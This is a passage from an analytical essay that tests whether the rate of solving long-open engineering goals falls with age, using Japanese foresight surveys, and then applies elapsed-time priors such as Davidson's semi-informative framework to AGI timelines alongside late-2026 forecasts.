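| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average, weighted by the number of topics in each list, 29% of topics were not realized at this age. If partial realization counts as success, the early rate was therefore about 7% a year. By 2009 the four older lists were another five to 20 years older, so many more of their topics should have been realized if the rate had stayed the same. The next table compares three predictions for all five lists with the panels' result.

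| What happened after the first assessment | Share not realized by 2009 |
|---|---|
| Each list kept its early rate | 18% |
| Each list behaved like a Lindy pool | 23% |
| No further topic came true | 29% |
| Result in 2009 | about 30% |

The Lindy row uses the same kind of gamma pools as for Kahn and Wiener's list, fitted to each list's first assessment. The actual result is worse than even the Lindy prediction, and about the same as if progress on the remaining topics had stopped. With so many topics, the random error in the 2009 share is less than one percentage point.

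The panels' standards are a larger source of error. Different experts made the assessments at different dates, and whether a topic is "partly realized" is very much a matter of judgment. A change in standards could explain some of the gap, but it would have to be large to explain all of it. For a constant rate to fit, the 2009 panels would have had to reject about 500 topics that the earlier standards would have accepted, out of 3,171 on the four older lists.

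The result also depends on what counts as success. Only about 18% of the topics were fully realized at the first assessment, or about 1.1% a year. That share kept growing, so the near-halt applies only to topics that had seen no recognized success by then. It does not show that the rate of full realization fell. The same pattern would appear if topics succeeded partially and then took a long time to succeed fully.

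### Why progress on the remaining topics slowed

Part of the fall probably comes from a mix of easy and hard topics. Yokoo reports that topics the experts expected soon were more likely to be realized, so the experts could recognize some of the difference in difficulty beforehand. The share of easy topics also varied between lists. According to 未来工学研究所, topics expected in the near term made up 24% of the 1971 list but 2% of the 1992 list. This could explain why the fully realized share at the first assessment fell from 28% to 10%, even if the pace of technology did not change. The comparison above avoids this problem by projecting each list forward from its own early rate.

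Some goals also lost their purpose when an alternative technology arrived. The panels gave this as a reason for around 30% of the unrealized topics on the 1987 and 1992 lists, including a worldwide telephone-based data network called ISDN, which the experts had expected by 2004. In such cases the goal's own chance of success does fall, because people stop working on it. A forecaster can learn far more from the reason they stopped than from the goal's age.

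Superseded topics cannot explain the whole slowdown. If 30% of the unrealized topics on all five lists had been superseded, removing those same topics from both counts would leave an unrealized share of 22% at the first assessment and 23% in 2009, so there is still no sign of progress on the remaining topics.

Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall, and the panels cited it for more than 75% of unrealized topics in medicine and health care. Experts in successive surveys kept moving back the expected date for one such topic, a treatment that prevents cancer from spreading. In 1992 they expected it to be in practical use by 2007, 15 years later. In 2009 they expected a drug by 2023, 14 years later, and general clinical use by 2032, 23 years later. The expected wait either stayed about the same or grew by half, depending on which of the 2009 forecasts corresponds to "practical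 use". An expert who keeps estimating 15 years, however long the problem has been open, is forecasting as though the rate of solution were constant.

The example also shows that a sustained effort may not succeed within a few decades, even though Davidson argues that hopeless fields tend to die out. Researchers kept working on the problem because it mattered so much to patients.

### A formal test that the data would allow

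No study appears to have formally tested whether the rate at which engineering goals are met stays constant or falls the longer they remain open. The calculation above is a rough comparison of two published percentages. It can't replace a survival analysis of individual topics, which would use the same topics at every date and allow for differences between fields.

The Japanese assessments could support such a test. Yokoo explains that every survey from the fifth onward reassessed the earlier lists, so experts have assessed the 1971 list at least five times. NISTEP, the Japanese government institute responsible for the later surveys, included a chapter on the first two lists in its report on the sixth survey, with separate sections on topics realized early and topics still unrealized. If the original ratings still exist, a researcher could identify the two assessments between which each topic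 was realized. Yokoo did not compare expected with actual years because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realized. However, survival methods can handle a date known only to lie within an interval.

In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and found that about 70% were at least partly realized (未来工学研究所, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査*, 2023). They included 147 topics from the 1992 list that the 2009 panels had judged unrealized. A smaller test needs only the number of these 147 that were at least partly realized by 2022. It should be about 85 if the topics kept the list's early rate of 6.7% a year, about 50 if they behaved like a Lindy pool, and close to zero if progress stopped.

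The published summary combines all 1,596 topics into one percentage, so readers cannot tell from it which of the three predictions was right. A separate count for the 147 topics would have a random error of only about six topics, small enough to tell the predictions apart. A low count would still need careful interpretation, because these topics did not reappear in the sixth or seventh survey, possibly because experts had already lost interest in them.

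## How well do these data transfer to artificial general intelligence?

The data on conjectures and engineering goals transfer poorly to AGI. They suggest that a hard problem can easily stay open for a century. But a forecast for AGI depends mostly on which past problems seem comparable, and much less on whether the solution rate falls with age. By late 2026 forecasters also have considerable direct evidence about AI, and many of them expect AGI far sooner than any elapsed-time prior would suggest.

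The most careful attempt at the transfer is Davidson's 2021 report on AGI timelines. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much research and computing went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson works out when this person should expect AGI.

### Four inputs

The start date, usually 1956, determines when failures begin to count. A trial is some fixed amount of effort, at first one calendar year. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, expresses how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

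1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, which gives a chance of 1/370 after 70 failed years. With v = 0.5 it would be 1/440, and with v = 10 it would be 1/307.

Multiplying the top and bottom by v gives v/(vN + n). This is the pooled rate a/(b+t) for a gamma mix of easy and hard problems, with v in place of a. The value of v therefore determines how Lindy-like the forecast is. At v = 1, the median remaining wait is the time already waited plus N − 1 years. As v grows, the rate approaches a constant 1/N.

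Davidson chose v by asking how much failure should change a forecaster's mind. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, 50 years of failure are not very surprising, so he thinks it unreasonable to drop to 1/600, as v = 0.1 implies. A hundred years of failure should lower the estimate below the 1/110 that v = 10 implies, so he rules out that value too. He settled on values from 0.5 to 1. He also rejects a constant rate, because nobody should still believe in a yearly chance of 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure.

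That argument is weak after only 70 years. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 2.2% at v = 0.5, 2.6% at v = 1 and 3.3% at a constant rate. The studies of conjectures are relevant to whether the rate is constant or falling, which changes the chance for AGI by about one percentage point.

### Four reference classes

The choice of N matters far more. Davidson based it on four classes of comparable problems.

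| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technology that such a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
| Development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
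| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first estimate relies on his 11 technologies. The second is a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a high yearly chance of success for each would mean more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable. For the third, he assumes that history contains two developments as transformative as AGI would be, and reasons that AGI can't be more likely than some development of that kind. The fourth is the solution rate from AI Impacts' survival curve.

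He thinks the conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, but he calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The conjecture figure does not quite fit the model that uses it. AI Impacts obtained 1/170, or 0.59% a year, by fitting a curve with a constant rate. Davidson's framework uses this figure as the first-trial probability, which applies only to the first year. With v = 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/240, or 0.42%, after 70 years. Half of such problems would then stay open for more than 169 years, compared with 117 on the fitted curve. To keep a half-life of 117 years, a model with a falling rate needs a first-trial probability of 1/118, which is about 44% higher than 1/170 but still well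 within a factor of three.

### The chance of AGI in the next ten years

When v = 1, the chance of a success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Counting from 1956, n is 70 in 2026. The table compares the priors over the following ten years.

| Prior | Yearly chance now | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (N = 2) | 1.4% | 12% |
| Constant rate from conjectures | 0.59% | 5.7% |
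| N = 118 | 0.53% | 5.1% |
| N = 170 | 0.42% | 4.0% |
| N = 300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |

Seventy years of failure lower Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, but lower an estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. Nearly all the pessimism in the last row was therefore already in the 1956 estimate. Davidson concludes more generally that "people have tried for ages and failed" cannot justify a very low chance of AGI. Someone who puts the ten-year chance below 1% must have started with a first-trial probability below about 1/900, and so must have expected that AGI would probably take nine centuries.

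A higher first-trial probability, on the other hand, can lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 also allows a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failure to build AGI by 2020 is so surprising that the chance of impossibility rises to 67%. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then 5.9%, slightly less than the 6.3% that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/100.

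Secondary accounts can confuse the framework's probabilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his chance of AGI by 2036 when a trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 9.6%.

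### Counting research and computing instead of years

This model counts a calendar year the same whether ten people or 100,000 worked on AI during it. As an alternative, Davidson treats each 1% increase in the total research on AI as a trial. He takes 4.3% a year as normal growth for a scientific field, based on the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for AI, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers.

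At 11% growth, each year has about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a normal field. The 70 years up to 2026 then count as 174 years of normal effort, and the next ten count as 25. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5.0%, nearly double the figure from counting calendar years.

Even faster growth would raise the forecast less than one might expect, because it also multiplies the past failures. If research has always grown at the same rate, the ten-year chance cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, however high that rate is. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives the same 12.5%. With v = 1, a forecaster can get a higher figure only by assuming that effort will speed up or by counting failures from a later date.

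Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. He assumes that five doublings of this amount count as one doubling of total research. In a normal field total research doubles in about 16 years, so each tenfold increase in computing counts as about 11 years of normal effort. By his figures, the largest amount grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. He expected it to grow by another three to six factors of ten by 2036, depending on how much companies would spend. With N = 300, these assumptions give a 7% to 13% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

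One variant also starts the count much later, when developers first used as much computing for one system as a human brain does in two weeks. It assumes a 50% chance of success by the time they use as much as animals' nervous systems did throughout evolution, which is 20 orders of magnitude more. Computing had grown by only about 2.5 of those 20 orders of magnitude by 2020, so the failure up to then is weak evidence, and the variant gives a 13% to 22% chance of success by 2036.

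His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on research and 15% based on computing. He gave the three equal initial weights, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. In 2021, this gave an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the chance by 2036 would be 4.6%.

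### Where AGI differs from a conjecture

AGI may arrive gradually, without the clear date that a proof has. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares this to hikers climbing through a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it, although later they are plainly above it. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current AI should already count as AGI, but he sets the bar higher. For planning, he prefers a threshold based on effects, such as AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. In a survival analysis, one researcher could therefore record AGI as achieved after 70 years, while another recorded it as still open. The Japanese panels had similar trouble with topics that were "partly realized".

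AGI may also need several separate breakthroughs, in which case the yearly rate rises before it falls. Suppose it needs two independent ones, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of having both within 100 years is about 25%, the same as for a single breakthrough with N = 300, but the chance of having both in the first year is one in 10,000. The yearly rate climbs for 70 years, peaks at about 0.35% in 2026, and slowly declines. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for the single breakthrough.

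The difference is small only because the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are still missing. Knowing that number can matter far more than knowing how long people have been working. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 when the number is known, applying Laplace's rule to each breakthrough from 1956. The chance was 20% if one was missing in 2020 and 0.8% if three were.

Effort also seems to have grown faster in AI than in mathematics. The number of mathematicians grew by about 2% a year by Hisano and Sornette's rough proxy, whereas estimates for AI researchers range from 3% to 21%. If the conjectures' rate of 0.59% a year came from 2% annual growth in effort, then under the percentage rule 11% growth would give 3.2% a year, or a 28% chance of AGI within ten years. This is about five times the 5.7% chance from applying the conjectures' rate directly. However, at 3.2%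 a year since 1956, there would have been a 90% chance of AGI by now, so its absence is evidence against that rate.

Progress on AI is also easier to see than progress on a conjecture. Anybody can test what an AI system can do, but an outsider may know little about a conjecture except its age. Davidson says his framework is less useful where people can measure how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. He deliberately left everything AI systems had achieved out of his forecasts. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

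### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Nobody in 1956 could have built AGI within a year, so it is unclear what a 1/300 chance of doing so means. Each research attempt also builds on the last, unlike repeated draws in a lottery.

Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic in this respect and gives three replies. The first is to start counting later, from a date when success was at least conceivable. The second is to use a model with several breakthroughs, which makes success in the early years very unlikely but gives similar forecasts after a few decades. The third is that the forecast doesn't need trials, because a forecaster can treat the curve as a description of their uncertainty about how much effort AGI requires. The first-trial probability is then the height at which the curve starts. He expects any other reasonable curve with the same starting assumptions to change the chance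 of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two.

The third reply answers the complaint about meaning. But the factor of two holds only if nothing marks out the years up to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely, as he acknowledges. That assumption was fair for someone isolated since 1956, but it is a poor one for someone who has followed AI in 2026.

The start date raises a similar difficulty, since people have wanted to automate their work for millennia. With N = 100, counting each year as a failed trial from 5000 BC instead of 1956 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Davidson objects that a year in antiquity brought far less technological progress than a year does now. If each year counts in proportion to its progress, the whole period before 1956 adds only 139 trials, and the chance is 5.0%.

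### AI tasks with expert forecasts

Narrower AI goals should be a better guide to AGI than conjectures. Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Work on these tasks is in the same field as work on AGI, uses the same tools and has seen similarly rapid growth in effort. Grace's team listed the tasks before anybody knew the outcomes, so the failures can still be counted.

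Nobody appears to have used the lists to estimate whether overdue tasks take longer still. That would require knowing when AI first managed each task, under a consistent rule for what counts as success.

Suppose the experts give a group of tasks a median of ten years, and half are still undone after ten. If AI accomplishes tasks at a constant rate, it should complete half of the remaining tasks within another ten years. If the group behaves like a Lindy pool with the same median, AI should complete a third. If better AI raises the rate for every task, AI should complete more than half. Distinguishing a half from a third would require about 70 overdue tasks, more than the few dozen on the lists. The outcomes are also not independent, because one new model can accomplish several tasks at once.

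There may not be many overdue tasks to study. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. If the task forecasts have the same bias, the overdue tasks will be unusually hard, and slow progress on them could come from their difficulty instead of their age.

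Grace and colleagues also ask AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord, the wait these researchers expected shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A year without success should have left their expected wait unchanged if they believed in a constant rate, and lengthened it if they believed in a Lindy effect, so they were evidently responding to something else.

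### Forecasts in late 2026

The average Metaculus forecast shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Ord reproduces a graph in which the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Under the time-invariant rule, five more years without AGI would have added five years to the median wait.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

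In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" (an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers) will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

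METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace, so its estimate is uncertain. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, has a section on the many sceptics, but also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

Ege Erdil, who helped derive the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, is a prominent advocate of longer timelines. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about three decades away. In a debate on the same podcast in late November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. The time-invariant rule would give a median of 2096 if the count starts in 1956.

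Ord argues that nobody should have either short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anybody to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Most of these people have wide ranges themselves. Earlier in 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The table compares Ord's forecast for transformative AI with three elapsed-time priors. The 80% range leaves out the shortest 10% and the longest 10% of waits.

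| Forecast | Median wait from 2026 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 12 years | 3 to 100 years |
| Time-invariant rule | 70 years | 8 to 630 years |
| Constant 0.59% a year | 117 years | 18 to 390 years |
| N = 300, v = 1 | 369 years | 41 to 3,300 years |

Even this deliberately broad forecast has a median about one-sixth of the shortest median among the priors. Most of that difference must come from direct evidence about AI. His forecast is closer to the priors at the long end, where he gives a 10% chance that the wait exceeds a century.

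### How much weight the prior keeps

A forecaster can combine the prior with direct evidence by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Evidence has a strength of 10 if it is ten times as likely to appear when AGI is less than ten years away as when it is not. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI within ten years.

| Prior | No direct evidence | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
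|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| Constant 0.59% a year | 5.7% | 38% | 86% |
| N = 300, v = 1 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |

The choice of prior still matters a great deal if the evidence is moderately strong, but all three priors make AGI within ten years likely if it is very strong. The strength of the evidence available in 2026 is a matter of judgment, and forecasters have to avoid counting any of it twice. For example, if they use growth in computing to increase the number of trials, they should not also treat it as separate evidence that AGI is close.

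Shorter deadlines require stronger evidence. To reach even odds of AGI within a single year, someone who starts from Laplace's rule needs evidence with a strength of 71, and someone who starts from N = 300 needs 369. This is a reason to examine METR's estimate closely before accepting the November forecasts, but not a reason to dismiss the forecasts. Several famous old problems were solved within months of one another, which shows that a low yearly rate in the past is compatible with sudden success.

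The prior would regain importance if progress stalled for reasons nobody understood. Forecasters would then know little about how much work remained, which is the situation Davidson designed his framework for. For now, another year without AGI would affect the two kinds of forecast very differently. If 2027 ended without AGI, the yearly chance with N = 300 would fall only from 1/370 to 1/371, while the AI Futures Project would have to explain what went wrong with its forecast.
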